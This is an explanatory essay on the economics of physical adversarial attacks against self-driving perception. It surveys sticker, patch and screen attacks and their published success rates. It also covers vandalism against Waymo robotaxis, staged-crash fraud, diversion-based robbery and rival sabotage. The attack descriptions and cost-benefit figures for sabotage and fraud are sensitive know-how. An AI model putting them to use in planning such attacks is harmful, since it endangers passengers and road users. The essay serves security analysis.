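# Who would attack self-driving perception, and whether it would pay

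## How perception is attacked and how an attacker's gain is reckoned

A self-driving vehicle relies on a description of the road that its software computes from sensor signals. A physical adversarial attack is a change to the scene, or to the signals reaching a sensor, designed to make that description wrong. Researchers have mounted such attacks with stickers, posters, projected images, lasers and 3D-printed objects. In their survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) counted 48 papers that presented new attacks in roughly the field's first five years. Those papers are mostly about whether an attack can work. Whether anyone would bother to carry one out is a separate question that depends on who wants the result and what it is worth to them.

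### From sensor signals to a driving decision

Perception is the part of a driving system that turns camera, lidar and radar signals into a description of the road and the objects on it. The survey *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) describes what each sensor contributes. Cameras supply color and fine detail, which let the system read signs and traffic lights, but they work poorly in low light. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, producing a three-dimensional point cloud with precise shape and depth. Radar uses radio waves to measure range and speed. It works in fog and rain but has a coarser resolution.

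Many vehicles combine these signals, which engineers call fusion. In early fusion, the software merges raw or nearly raw data before detecting objects. In late fusion, it detects objects in each sensor's data separately and then matches the results. For example, a box around a car in the lidar data and a box in the camera image count as one car if they overlap enough. If an attacker fools one sensor, data from another may therefore still contradict it. Khan and colleagues warn that the matching rule can itself be attacked.

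The rest of the system works from perception's output. Suppose perception detects a cyclist ahead. Localization estimates the vehicle's position, prediction estimates where the cyclist will be in a few seconds, planning chooses a path that leaves the cyclist room, and control turns that path into steering and braking. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so an early error can make the vehicle steer or brake wrongly.

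Current systems blur these stages because one learned model now handles much of the processing. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the software behind a robotaxi service that had by then driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver. A fast module fuses camera, lidar and radar data, while a slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle on the road ahead. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate a path, which a separate onboard layer then checks. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla and Wayve describe their systems in similar terms. The checking layer is one more obstacle for an attacker, but Waymo's post gives no test results against adversarial patches, which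 are printed patterns computed to mislead a vision model.

It also matters whether a person is watching. A driver using driver assistance must be ready to take over at any moment and can brake for a stop sign that the software missed, but a robotaxi has no driver to do this.

### Hiding, creating and mislabelling

An attacker can try to cause three kinds of perception error. Hiding an object makes the system miss something that is there, such as a stop sign or the car in front. Creating an object makes the system detect something that is not there, such as an obstacle in an empty lane. Mislabelling an object makes the system put it in the wrong class, such as classifying a red light as green.

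The best-known example is a mislabelling attack by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017). In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in shapes meant to pass for graffiti. A sign classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames filmed by a smartphone mounted on a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour. With similar stickers, a second classifier output a speed limit of 80 in 87.5% of the frames from its own drive-by test.

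These experiments tested only classifiers, which receive a picture of one object and return a label. They did not involve a vehicle's planner or brakes. The researchers had built both classifiers, knew their internal workings, and cropped the sign out of each image by hand. When they cropped less exactly, the rate of the intended wrong label fell to an average of 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other, although both still usually mislabeled the stop sign. Some of the laboratory successes were also narrow. At five feet and an angle of 45 degrees, the first classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%.

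Within months, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran the same images and videos through two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. A detector has a harder job than a classifier because it must search a whole scene, draw a box around each object and label what is in the box. Both detectors found the stickered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues argued that a detector's boxes are never exact, so the pattern is shifted and rescaled within them, which probably makes it ineffective. They added that no vehicle needs to label a neatly cropped photograph of a sign. They said that nobody had yet shown detectors to be vulnerable, but did not claim that detectors were immune.

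Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues soon redesigned the patterns, and in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) they made the detector YOLO v2 miss a stop sign in about 85% of indoor video frames. Outdoors the figure was 72.5% for a full poster and 63.5% for stickers. The poster also showed some transfer, meaning success against a model other than the one it was designed on. Faster R-CNN missed the sign in 85.9% of indoor frames but only 40.2% of outdoor ones. In a preliminary experiment, stickers made the detector report stop signs that did not exist. Eykholt and colleagues called the two errors "disappearance" and "creation"; *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) uses "hiding" and "appearing".

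Lu and colleagues were right about the 2017 stickers, but the reassurance did not last, because the 2018 attacks worked at distances up to 30 feet. Still, fooling the detector does not necessarily change how the vehicle drives. A car that had registered the sign from farther away might already be braking. Driving software also tracks objects from frame to frame, so it can tolerate a few missed detections. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack can succeed against the detector up to 98% of the time and still leave tracking unaffected. Only 25.4% of the attack and defense studies they surveyed measured any effect on driving, and the share was 7.4% for camera object detection, the most studied target. When they simulated stop-sign attacks under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, the results for the detector and the vehicle often contradicted each other.

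The published percentages, then, are mostly rates of error per frame. An attacker needs to know how often the vehicle does what he wants.

### Crash, halt or diversion

If perception misses a vehicle ahead or a stop sign, or misplaces the lane, the vehicle can crash, which is the outcome researchers most often have in mind. The vehicle may also break a traffic rule without crashing. Shen and colleagues list this as a goal in its own right because it can bring fines and damage a company's reputation.

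To halt a vehicle, an attacker has to cause the opposite error. If perception reports an obstacle that is not there, or a red light that never changes, the vehicle may stay stopped in the road and block the traffic behind it. This need not hurt anyone, although a sudden stop at speed could cause a collision.

Diversion means bringing the vehicle to a place the attacker has chosen while it keeps driving normally. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Crash* with an attacking car that drives in front of the victim and shows changing patterns on a rear screen. A camera beside the screen records the victim's response, and software uses it to pick the next pattern. In simulation, the method brought the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes, and they also tried it on a small model car. The driving models they attacked relied mainly on camera images, so the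 result carries over poorly to a vehicle that fuses lidar and radar and checks its path separately. A diversion also takes more work than putting a sticker on a sign, because it occupies a car and its equipment for the whole trip.

Which of these outcomes counts as success depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants the cargo intact gains nothing from a crash, while a gentle stop is no use to someone who wants an injury claim. The chance of success therefore depends on both the attack and its purpose.

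### The attacker's sum

Economists have a standard way of treating such a choice. The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), proposed that a person commits an offense if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in other activities. On this view offenders need not have unusual motives. They face different benefits and costs. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offense as

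q·U(Y − f) + (1 − q)·U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offense, "monetary plus psychic", f is the punishment expressed in money, q is the probability of conviction, and U converts income into satisfaction. For a person who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this reduces to Y − q·f: the gain less the expected penalty.

An attack on perception adds some costs of its own. For n placements,

expected net gain = n·p·B − K − n·m − expected penalty

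- n is the number of placements, that is, the number of times the attacker puts the attack in front of vehicles.
- p is the success chance: the probability that one placement produces the outcome the attacker wants.
- B is the gain: what one success is worth to the attacker, in money or otherwise.
- K is the crafting cost, which the attacker pays once to design and test the attack.
- m is the placement cost, which the attacker pays again each time.
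- The expected penalty is the probability of punishment times its size, over the whole series of placements.

An attack is rational only if its net gain is positive and exceeds that of the best substitute, meaning another way to achieve the same end. An attack on a road sign that would net $10,000 is still a mistake if pulling the sign out of the ground would net $12,000.

Suppose, using invented figures, that K is $5,000, m is $50 and p is 10%. Each placement also carries a 0.5% chance of a punishment equivalent to $40,000, an expected penalty of $200. Twenty placements then cost $5,000 + $1,000 + $4,000 = $10,000 and bring two successes on average, so the attacker breaks even if each success is worth $5,000.

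| Change to the example | Gain per success needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | $5,000 |
| Crafting cost falls by half | $3,750 |
| Success chance falls by half | $10,000 |
| Ten placements instead of twenty | $7,500 |

Halving an attack's chance of success reduces the attacker's gain far more than halving the cost of crafting the attack raises it. This is one reason it matters so much that an attack that fools the detector may not fool the vehicle.

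The attacker also does not freely choose n. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith (2003) derived a similar formula for thieves who use one software flaw against many organizations. They divided the expected profit from a single theft (success chance times loot, minus conviction chance times fine) by the probability that each use exposes the flaw and leads to a repair. The result is the value of the flaw, and the most a thief should pay to find it. Dividing by this probability gives the total expected profit because a flaw with a 5% chance of exposure per use lasts for 20 uses on average. If that chance doubles, the flaw lasts for 10 uses, as in the last row of the table.

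More placements help only up to a point, because they spread K more thinly but m and the penalty recur every time. In the example, each placement costs $250 and works one time in ten, so an attack whose success is worth less than $2,500 loses money however many placements are made. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (Herley, 2014) makes the same distinction between online attacks whose cost barely rises with the number of victims, such as mass phishing, and attacks that take effort for each victim. Attacks that require physical proximity belong to the second group, since getting close to a million people costs much more than getting close to one. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) argues that an attacker who must put effort into each target has to pick targets of above-average value and be able to tell which they are. A sticker on a busy junction partly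 avoids this problem because many vehicles pass it, but a diversion does not.

The formula leaves a good deal out. Thrill comes from the attempt as much as from success, so it should not be multiplied by p. Ideology can make a person indifferent to punishment, or even make them welcome a trial. Schechter and Smith restricted their model to thieves for a related reason. They assumed that thieves, unlike terrorists, avoid attacks on which they expect to lose money. The formula also ignores taste for risk. Becker thought the evidence of the time suggested that offenders like risk, so they might take a gamble that loses money on average.

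Attackers may also misjudge their gain. Someone who reads that stickers fooled a classifier in 100% of images may mistake that figure for the chance of a crash, and attack at a loss. Even a careful attacker will have incomplete information about a vehicle's software, its other sensors and how soon its operator would notice. Becker did not assume perfect knowledge, and people act on the values they believe, so the calculation of gain is more useful for identifying who has a reason to attack than for predicting who will.

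Attackers differ mostly in B. Researchers have published some figures for K and m, and for a given attack on a given system these should be of the same order for everyone, since everyone pays for similar equipment and labor (an insider may get the design work cheaper). B is not constrained in this way. It may be amusement, revenge, publicity or a military advantage, and when it is money, it seldom comes immediately. Herley observed that an attacker with no financial aim has often finished once he gains access, while one who wants money still has to turn access into cash. Likewise, a protester has succeeded when the car stops in front of a camera, but a fraudster who causes a collision still has to get an insurer to pay. In the example above, an attacker who gets $20 of entertainment from a stalled car loses $9,960 on twenty placements. An attacker for whom each success is worth $50,000 gains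 $90,000 from the same stickers on the same signs.

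## Vandals, protesters and displaced drivers

For years, people have stalled and damaged robotaxis for reasons other than money. Some enjoy the spectacle, while others want attention for a cause or want to hurt a company they resent. They spend almost nothing on these attacks. 9to5Google's *Unhappy Arizona residents slashing Waymo tires, derailing self-driving cars, more* reports at least 21 attacks on Waymo's cars in Arizona from 2017 on, ranging from mischief to a man with a handgun who tried to scare a safety driver.

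### The Denver eggings

Waymo began testing in Denver in September 2025, as The Colorado Sun (2026) reported, and opened a limited service there a year later. A man began throwing eggs at its cars the same month. He pulls his car in front of a Waymo, which stops, then sets traffic cones around it, throws eggs at it and drives off. Sometimes he throws the eggs without getting out of his car. Waymo counts at least 30 episodes, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). A company investigator reported seven of them to the police.

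The man stops the car without using an adversarial pattern. The car recognizes the cones correctly, and its software treats them as marking a no-go zone, as Tangermann (2026) explains in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*.

Waymo says it spent about $2,000 on cleaning and had to take the egged cars out of service for a time. It reported no permanent damage. Cleaning cost about $67 per episode if the $2,000 covers all 30, or about $290 if it covers only the seven in the police report. Lost fares would add to the cost.

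Nobody has published what the man spends. Suppose he throws one $4 carton of eggs each time and paid $80 for the cones. Thirty episodes then cost him $200, and Waymo loses $10 for every dollar he spends. If we also count half an hour of his time per episode at $20 an hour, the total rises to $500 and the ratio falls to 4 to 1. On these assumptions each egging costs him between $7 and $17, and he presumably values it at more than that, since he has come back about 30 times. Crafting a patch for $5,000, the invented figure used earlier, would add $167 per episode if spread over all 30.

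His motive is unconfirmed. Police traced the Corolla to a company that leases cars to drivers for Lyft, a ride-hailing firm that competes with Waymo. Tangermann suggests that he may therefore resent driverless cabs. That is a reasonable guess, but the registration is weak evidence of why he throws eggs. Although it makes it more likely that he drives for a living, a Lyft driver could dislike Waymos just because of how they behave in traffic.

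The Denver district attorney's office declined to press charges. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," its spokesman said. The office added that it was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city attorney on a legal way to stop the man. On December 3, 2026, Stumpf reported in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that officials were still investigating and had charged nobody, although police had photographs and video of him.

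### What a displaced driver would gain

If the guess about Denver is right and the man is a driver losing work to robotaxis, the eggings still do almost nothing for his income. Suppose, again with invented figures, that taking one Waymo off the road for a day frees 20 rides, and that 2,000 human drivers compete for them. His share is a hundredth of a ride, and the rest go to drivers who took no part in the egging. Waymo's cars also drive about 4 million miles a week, by Stumpf's figures, so a few dirty ones do not slow the company's growth.

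Revenge is different because the person who takes it gets all of the satisfaction. Becker's formula counts that satisfaction as "psychic" income, alongside money. A displaced driver who attacks robotaxis is therefore probably acting out of anger over lost fares rather than to win them back.

Drivers who want to protect their work have a better option in politics. Hong (2026) reports in *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered* that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, has refused to renew Waymo's license and has cited the city's taxi drivers as a main concern. That refusal affects the company's whole business in the city, which egging its cars could not do. But political action takes organization and a sympathetic mayor, and a single angry driver may have neither.

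People with no known connection to driving work have shown the same kind of anger. One night in January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes and screamed at the three people inside for "giving money to a robot", according to SFist (2026). The car stayed where it was because its software will not let it move when a person is too close, so the man needed no equipment to keep it there. Futurism adds that opponents of Waymo have learned to exploit this rule. Neither account gives the man's occupation, so the Denver case, with its leased Corolla, is still the closest one here to an attack by a displaced driver.

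### Pranks, protests and burned cars

In July 2025 Riley Walz, a 23-year-old software engineer, gathered 50 people at dusk on a dead-end street in San Francisco, where they all ordered a Waymo at the same time. Nobody got in, and the cars left after about ten minutes. Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee. KFI AM 640's *Tech Prankster Sends 50 Waymo Cars to San Francisco Dead End* (2025) reports that the company then disabled rides within two blocks until the next morning. Walz called the stunt a "Waymo DDoS", after the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a server with requests.

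The motive was amusement. SFist (2025) reported that Walz wrote that everyone was giddy and that people cheered as more cars arrived. The group paid Waymo $250 in fees. Waymo has published no figure for its loss, but if each of the 50 cars missed one $20 fare, the company lost $1,000 before subtracting those fees, or $4 for every dollar the group spent. The prank exploited the booking system and did not interfere with the cars' perception.

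Fire costs the operator far more. During protests against federal immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people damaged at least six Waymos and burned some completely, and Waymo withdrew its cars from downtown. Mathews (2025), in *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests*, cites analysts' estimates of $150,000 to $200,000 per car. If all six had been total losses, they would have cost Waymo $0.9 million to $1.2 million. Someone who spends $10 on fuel and a lighter to destroy one car costs the operator at least $15,000 per dollar spent.

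It is unclear whether anyone in Los Angeles set out to attack robotaxis. The protesters were demonstrating against the immigration authorities. *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests* (Ticong) reports that the crowd also wrecked electric scooters, and that some of the Waymo cars had been dropping off passengers nearby. A Waymo spokesperson said the company had "no reason to believe" that people had singled out its cars. The crowd may have attacked them simply because they were large, expensive and unoccupied. Fortune (2024) also could not determine whether a crowd that burned a Waymo in San Francisco's Chinatown in February 2024 acted out of malice or in a celebration that got out of hand.

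Slashing a car's tires does more damage than egging it and less than setting it on fire. OECD's *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024) describes a San Francisco case in which prosecutors alleged 17 attacks over three days, each causing more than $400 of damage. The alleged damage totals at least $6,800, and the attacker's only expense was presumably a knife.

None of these attackers used an adversarial pattern. The costs marked "assumed" in the table are rough guesses, so only the differences in scale mean much.

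| Case | Likely motive | Attacker's outlay | Operator's loss | Loss per dollar of outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver eggings, 2026 | Unconfirmed | $200 (assumed) | About $2,000, plus lost fares | $10 |
| San Francisco window attack, 2026 | Anger at automation | Nothing | Unpublished | Cannot be calculated |
| San Francisco false bookings, 2025 | Amusement | $250 | $1,000 (assumed) | $4 |
| Los Angeles burnings, 2025 | Political protest | $10 per car (assumed) | $150,000 to $200,000 per car destroyed | $15,000 to $20,000 |
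| San Francisco tire slashing, 2024 | Unknown | $20 (assumed) | At least $6,800 | $340 |

Anyone who mainly wanted to cost Waymo money would slash tires or burn cars. The Denver man has a car and has caught Waymos about 30 times, but he still throws eggs, so he probably isn't trying to cost the company money, or else he is unwilling to do anything worse. Walz's prank has the lowest ratio in the table, yet Fortune was still writing about it a year later.

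### Would vandals use patches if they were easy to get?

People who dislike robotaxis adopt new tactics. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a TikTok video in July 2023 showing that a traffic cone on the hood disables a robotaxi. The group wanted to influence an upcoming vote on whether to let Waymo and Cruise expand, and residents were soon using cones this way. Nobody knows whether the Denver man saw the video, and he puts his cones around the car instead of on it. Still, the spread of the tactic in San Francisco suggests that vandals and protesters would try a printed pattern if someone posted a file and a video of it working.

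Vandals, protesters and displaced drivers would probably not keep using an adversarial patch. A cone stops the car at once, and the person holding it can see that it has worked. With a patch on a road sign, every car might drive past normally all afternoon, because many patterns that fool a detector don't change how the vehicle drives. Making the patch free would remove the cost of making it but would not make it more likely to work.

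A patch also tends not to do what these people want. The Denver man needs a car to stand still while he throws eggs at it, and making it misread a speed limit would not stop it. A pattern that hides a stop sign might cause a crash, which would hurt passengers and other road users and turn the public against a group like Safe Street Rebel. A pattern that made the car detect an obstacle would suit both the man and the group, but they can already get the same result with a cone.

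Vandals' behavior so far fits this view but does not prove it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues published their stop-sign stickers in 2017. Three years later, a man in Arizona spent a day following Waymo's vans in his car and throwing eggs at several, according to The Truth About Cars' *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* (2021). The man in Denver also used eggs in 2026. Walz, who writes software for a living, chose the ordinary booking app. But patches have required design work and testing throughout this period, so these cases cannot show what people would do if patches were easy to get.

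A working pattern that circulated while cones still worked would provide a better test. The claim would gain support if vandals used the pattern and look wrong if they ignored it. If Waymo found a way for its cars to escape from cones, vandals would have to choose between patterns and cruder methods such as paint and knives, and they seem more likely to choose the cruder methods.

Someone who wants to keep robotaxis off their street would have a real use for a patch. In October 2025 a San Francisco resident, tired of Waymos driving into a dead-end street, blocked the way with a cone and a sign. The resident had already complained to the city without result, according to Slashdot's *Desperate to Stop Waymo's Dead-End Detours*. The cone blocked human drivers too, so the sign asked them to put it back after they had passed. A pattern that turned away only robotaxis, all night and with nobody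 standing by, would clearly have worked better. But the resident would presumably have been satisfied if Waymo had changed its routes.

### Is being seen part of the reward?

These attackers often want publicity. Safe Street Rebel's video reached far more people than the stopped cars did. Walz posted about the false bookings and had an audience of 50 on the spot. *Waymos stalled, confused as people climb, flip off from robotaxis in California* (Wang, 2025) reported that a crowd cheered on a man who jumped off the top of a Waymo in San Francisco's Marina District in 2025. Pictures of burning Waymos became some of the best-known images of the Los Angeles protests, and an unnoticed wrong turn would have given the protesters nothing to photograph.

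Favorable press coverage can add to an attacker's reward. 94.5 The Buzz's *Denver's Mystery Egg Bandit Keeps Trapping Waymo Cars and Throwing Eggs* (2026) called the eggings a "righteous fight", and Scottish Legal News' *And finally… God's work* put its approval in the headline. The coverage cannot be why the Denver man started, because it dates from late November, two months and about 30 episodes after he began. He may enjoy the attention now, but he drives away each time, and the reports mention no video or statement from him.

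Other cases also count against the claim. Motor1 describes a group in Austin that trapped a Waymo, where one of the men grabbed the phone of a woman who was filming and hurt her finger. Even Walz waited from July to October before posting about the false bookings. Many attackers seem to want people to see the stalled car without learning who stalled it. A patch could offer them some anonymity, since whoever sticks it up can leave before a car arrives, but they would then miss seeing the car stall.

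Waymo could test how much an audience motivates attackers, because its cars record their surroundings. If spectators are a large part of the reward, attacks should cluster in busy places and become more frequent after news coverage. If attacks mostly happen on empty streets and don't increase after coverage, that would suggest attackers find the act satisfying in itself.

A campaigner who wants regulators to think robotaxis are unsafe is the one attacker who would gain a good deal from hiding the attack itself. When a car stops because of a cone, onlookers can see the cone and may blame whoever put it there. A car that stops or runs a red light for no visible reason makes its software look bad, and stickers that pass for graffiti could create that impression. The campaigner would risk a lot, because one discovered sticker would discredit the campaign and could make the car's genuine mistakes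 look like sabotage too. Nobody in the Denver, San Francisco, Los Angeles or Austin cases tried to pass off an attack as a software failure.

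## Fraudsters, robbers, rival companies and short sellers

Other attackers would want money. They could try to get it from an insurer, a passenger, a competitor's customers, other investors or the operator.

### Staged collisions

Fraudsters already stage crashes to collect from insurers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Trial Jury Convicts New Orleans Personal Injury Attorneys* (2026) describes a ring that did so from about December 2011 to December 2024. Lawyers paid drivers called "slammers" to crash cars carrying recruited passengers into other vehicles. The ring preferred to hit 18-wheel trucks, which carry large commercial policies. A "spotter" drove the slammer away, the passengers claimed injuries, and the lawyers sued for them. The lawyers often encouraged passengers to have neck and back surgery they did not need, because higher medical bills lead to larger settlements.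 Prosecutors have charged 63 people.

A perception attack would have to compete with the ring's prices. *Staging 31 Big Rig Crashes Sends Man To Prison* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one of the lawyers paid $1,000 per passenger for a crash with a tractor-trailer and $500 per passenger for any other crash. He represented 77 plaintiffs from 31 crashes, about 2.5 per crash, so a staged truck crash cost him roughly $2,500, including the driver, the getaway car and the people who would claim to be hurt. He spent at most $77,000 at those rates and collected more than $1 million. The attacker in the invented example used earlier pays $6,000 to craft and place an attack that works twice, which is $3,000 per success before he recruits any passengers.

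Payouts from staged crashes vary widely. A truck crash staged in 2015 led to $4.7 million in insurance claims, according to FleetOwner's *Court orders three more people to pay fleet $5.5 million* (2022). After another staged crash in May 2017, the truck's insurer paid just over $140,000 in settlements, according to Land Line's *Four more sentenced in New Orleans 'Operation Sideswipe' scheme*. New York's cases tend to be smaller. Claims Journal's *New York Arrests 16 in Crackdown on Staged Insurance Crashes* (2026) reports that 16 people were accused of seeking nearly $500,000 in total. One allegedly collected more than $18,000 by claiming that an Amazon truck had hit him.

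It is hard to know how common this is. New York insurers reported 43,811 suspected motor insurance frauds in 2025, up 80% since 2020 according to WSHU (2026). Those reports led to 243 investigations and 169 arrests. Streetsblog's *Hochul's Car Insurance Plan Blows Fraud Way Out Of Proportion* objects that the total number of reports includes theft, arson and fake insurance cards, and that insurers gain from alleging fraud because it lets them hold on to money. For staged crashes alone, the state claims 1,729 in 2023, less than half a percent of all reported crashes. If that count is even roughly right, several crashes are staged in New York each day. Estimates of the cost to drivers are also uncertain. New York's government says up to $300 a year, while Recamara (2026), in *Insurers back new bill to make staged car crashes a federal crime*, gives about $900 for the average American policy.

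A robotaxi operator looks like an even better target than a well-insured truck, though its wealth may not help a fraudster with a small claim. *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, an article in the trial lawyers' magazine *Advocate*, advises lawyers to assert several theories of liability. FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks* reports that in August 2025 a federal jury awarded $43 million plus $200 million in punitive damages over a crash in which Tesla's Autopilot was on. That crash killed one pedestrian and injured another, so a fraudster claiming a sore neck could expect far less. In New York, the operator's wealth doesn't matter for small claims, because no-fault insurance covers up to $50,000 whoever caused the crash.

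Staged crashes may also be harder to pull off with robotaxis. The Queens District Attorney's *Two Conspirators Sentenced for Staging Car Crashes on New York City Highways* describes three crashes in 2024 in which a man cut in front of another vehicle and braked hard. One victim stopped in time, so he reversed into her. A robotaxi that keeps its distance and reacts quickly would often stop in time too, which gives a fraudster a reason to attack its perception. A pattern on the back of his car that hid it from the robotaxi could make the robotaxi run into him. If the robotaxi had lidar, the attack would have to defeat that as well, because a car with a pattern on it still reflects laser pulses.

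Recordings are the main obstacle to staging a crash. Dashcam video exposed the Queens scheme by showing the driver leaving in a getaway car, and video also contradicted one of the people arrested in October 2026. A robotaxi always has a camera, which an ordinary driver may not. When a Waymo detects a collision, it alerts the company's staff, who review and confirm the crash, according to Waymo's *What to do after a collision*.

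Video might help a fraudster who used a pattern, though, because he could slow down normally and look like a victim when he was hit from behind, whereas braking hard for no reason looks suspicious. But he would need nobody to ask about the print on his car, and the operator has a strong reason to ask. An insurer may settle a $16,000 claim without much study, but a robotaxi that fails to see a car in front of it could kill someone next time, so engineers would replay the images to find out why. The New Orleans lawyer made his money from 31 crashes. A fraudster using a print might collect once, but a second crash involving the same print would look very suspicious.

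So far there is little sign of anyone trying. Caranante (2026), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Be Used to Stage Accidents?*, wrote that large-scale fraud involving autonomous vehicles "has not appeared yet". Her statement is more believable because she was writing for Ethos, which sells fraud investigations and would benefit from a scare. She also lists an easier fraud, in which a driver crashes a partly automated car and falsely blames the software. Fraudsters already target people who drive for ride-hailing apps. The California Department of Insurance's *Multiple individuals convicted on felony charges for orchestrating auto-fraud collision* (2025) reports that four people pleaded no contest over a staged collision with a ride-hailing driver.

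The closest case involving a robotaxi is a 2024 lawsuit in which Waymo alleged that a Tesla owner in Oakland ran a stop sign, rammed one of its cars twice and then posted online that "this Waymo just rekt me" (Dodds 2024, *Waymo sues alleged vandals who attacked its San Francisco robotaxis*). Waymo asked for about $183,000. It accused him of blaming Waymo for the crash, but not of filing a claim for it.

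### Robbery, kidnapping and cargo theft

A robber only needs the vehicle to stop or go somewhere convenient, and doesn't have to persuade anyone to pay. Sun and colleagues suggest three possible victims of JackZebra, the diversion attack described earlier: a robotaxi passenger in an unfamiliar city, a van carrying cash and a politically sensitive vehicle.

Each pattern on the lead car's screen is designed to make the victim's car steer in a particular direction. At a red light the screen goes blank, so the victim's car stops as usual. In simulation, the attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against each of the two driving models that Sun and colleagues tested.

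The simulated victim steers by a front camera, with help from GPS, motion sensors and a speedometer, and has no lidar or radar. The attacker has a copy of its driving model or of a similar one. Sun and colleagues tested patterns computed for one model against two variants of the same design on four routes, and the victims followed between 79% and 100% of the attacker's route. But all of these models used the same type of image-processing network, so the test is weak evidence of whether the attack would transfer to a system such as Waymo's.

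The routes were also short, with one to three intersections. For the two driving models together, the attack succeeded in 25 of 26 runs with one intersection and 20 of 26 with three. If every intersection is as hard as those in the three-intersection runs, the attack would succeed in only about 42% of runs with ten. The real rate may be higher, since simulator crashes caused some of the failures. A robber may also need just one wrong turn.

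The physical test was much more modest. Sun and colleagues put a phone on the back of one model car and had another follow it indoors. The second car was set to drive straight ahead. The "left" pattern on the phone's screen turned its steering about 20 degrees to the left on average, and the "right" pattern turned it 10 to 13 degrees to the right. So an image on a screen can steer a small camera-guided car, but nobody has yet used one to lead a full-sized car to a destination.

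The lead car could also stop while a second car behind keeps the robotaxi from reversing, which requires no screen or software. Diverting the robotaxi lets the robbers choose the place, such as an empty yard where there may be no witnesses, instead of a busy street. This matters for a kidnapping or for unloading a truck, but hardly for snatching a phone.

Robotaxi passengers are poor targets. If one carries a phone and some cash worth $300 to a thief, the robbery would not pay for the screen, let alone the time of the people in the lead car. The passenger may also notice the wrong turn and call the operator, whose staff can watch a trip live in urgent cases, according to The Next Web (2026). In the incident it describes, a Waymo employee apparently invented a mechanical fault to keep some teenagers in the car until the police came. But after a burglar in San Francisco used a Waymo as a getaway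 car, account data and footage reportedly failed to identify him, according to Knutsson's *Thief used a Waymo as a getaway car*. A masked robber standing outside the car might be just as hard to identify.

A kidnapper could demand far more, but he would have to know which robotaxi a rich person was in. He would then have to collect the ransom, which is the hardest part of any kidnapping, and a self-driving car would not make that easier.

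Cargo is a more promising target for robbers. CargoNet, which collects reports of freight theft in the United States and Canada, put the average value of a stolen load in 2024 at about $202,000. If a buyer of stolen goods pays 30% of that, the thieves get roughly $60,000. A driverless truck has nobody on board to resist the thieves or describe them afterwards, and diverting it to a side road at night would give them time to unload. But the operator knows where the truck is and would see it leave its route. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, equips them with lidar, so JackZebra's results don't apply to those trucks.

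Cargo thieves also pose as legitimate trucking companies, arrive at warehouses with false papers and have the staff load the goods for them. As long as this works, they have little reason to learn how to fool a self-driving truck's perception system.

### Sabotage by a rival

Some academic papers on these attacks suggest a competitor might carry them out. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack*, call business competition "a likely attack incentive". They argue that a car that swerves out of its lane damages its maker's reputation even if nobody crashes. They tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, with a road patch disguised as dirt. On recorded and simulated highway drives, the car left its lane within 0.9 to 1.3 seconds, less than the 2.3 seconds an average driver takes to react.

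*Security Challenges and Defense Opportunities of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Shen, 2022) makes the same argument about false GPS signals in almost the same words. It adds that over 40 companies were competing in the market, and that a rival would be well equipped because its own self-driving car could track the victim precisely. This is a fair point about cost, but Shen also co-wrote the 2020 paper, so the two passages amount to one opinion, and neither gives an example.

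There is no publicly documented case of a company attacking a rival's perception. Self-driving companies have fought over trade secrets instead. Waymo sued Uber in 2017 over files a departing engineer had taken, and Uber settled a year later for shares worth about $245 million. Unlike stolen designs, a rival's embarrassment would also benefit every other company in the market.

For this reason Shen's 40 competitors are, if anything, reassuring. Suppose sabotage costs an operator $100 million in business, and half of that goes to other self-driving companies and half to human drivers. Split evenly among 39 rivals, the $50 million comes to about $1.3 million each. In a market with only two operators, the saboteur gets the whole $50 million. The motive is strongest where there are few competitors, which is also where investigators would have the fewest suspects.

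The saboteur's own business might suffer too, because passengers may conclude that no robotaxi is safe. If the saboteur expected $2 billion from its robotaxis and public distrust reduced that by 3%, it would lose $60 million, more than it gained even in the market with two operators.

A company would also risk exposure, because it would need several employees to plan and carry out the attack, and any of them could report it. The patch that Sato and colleagues tested was 3.6 meters wide and 36 meters long, so a crew would have to lay it on a highway and retrieve it before anyone examined it. An employee with a lot of stock options could act alone, and seems more likely than a board of directors to do something this reckless.

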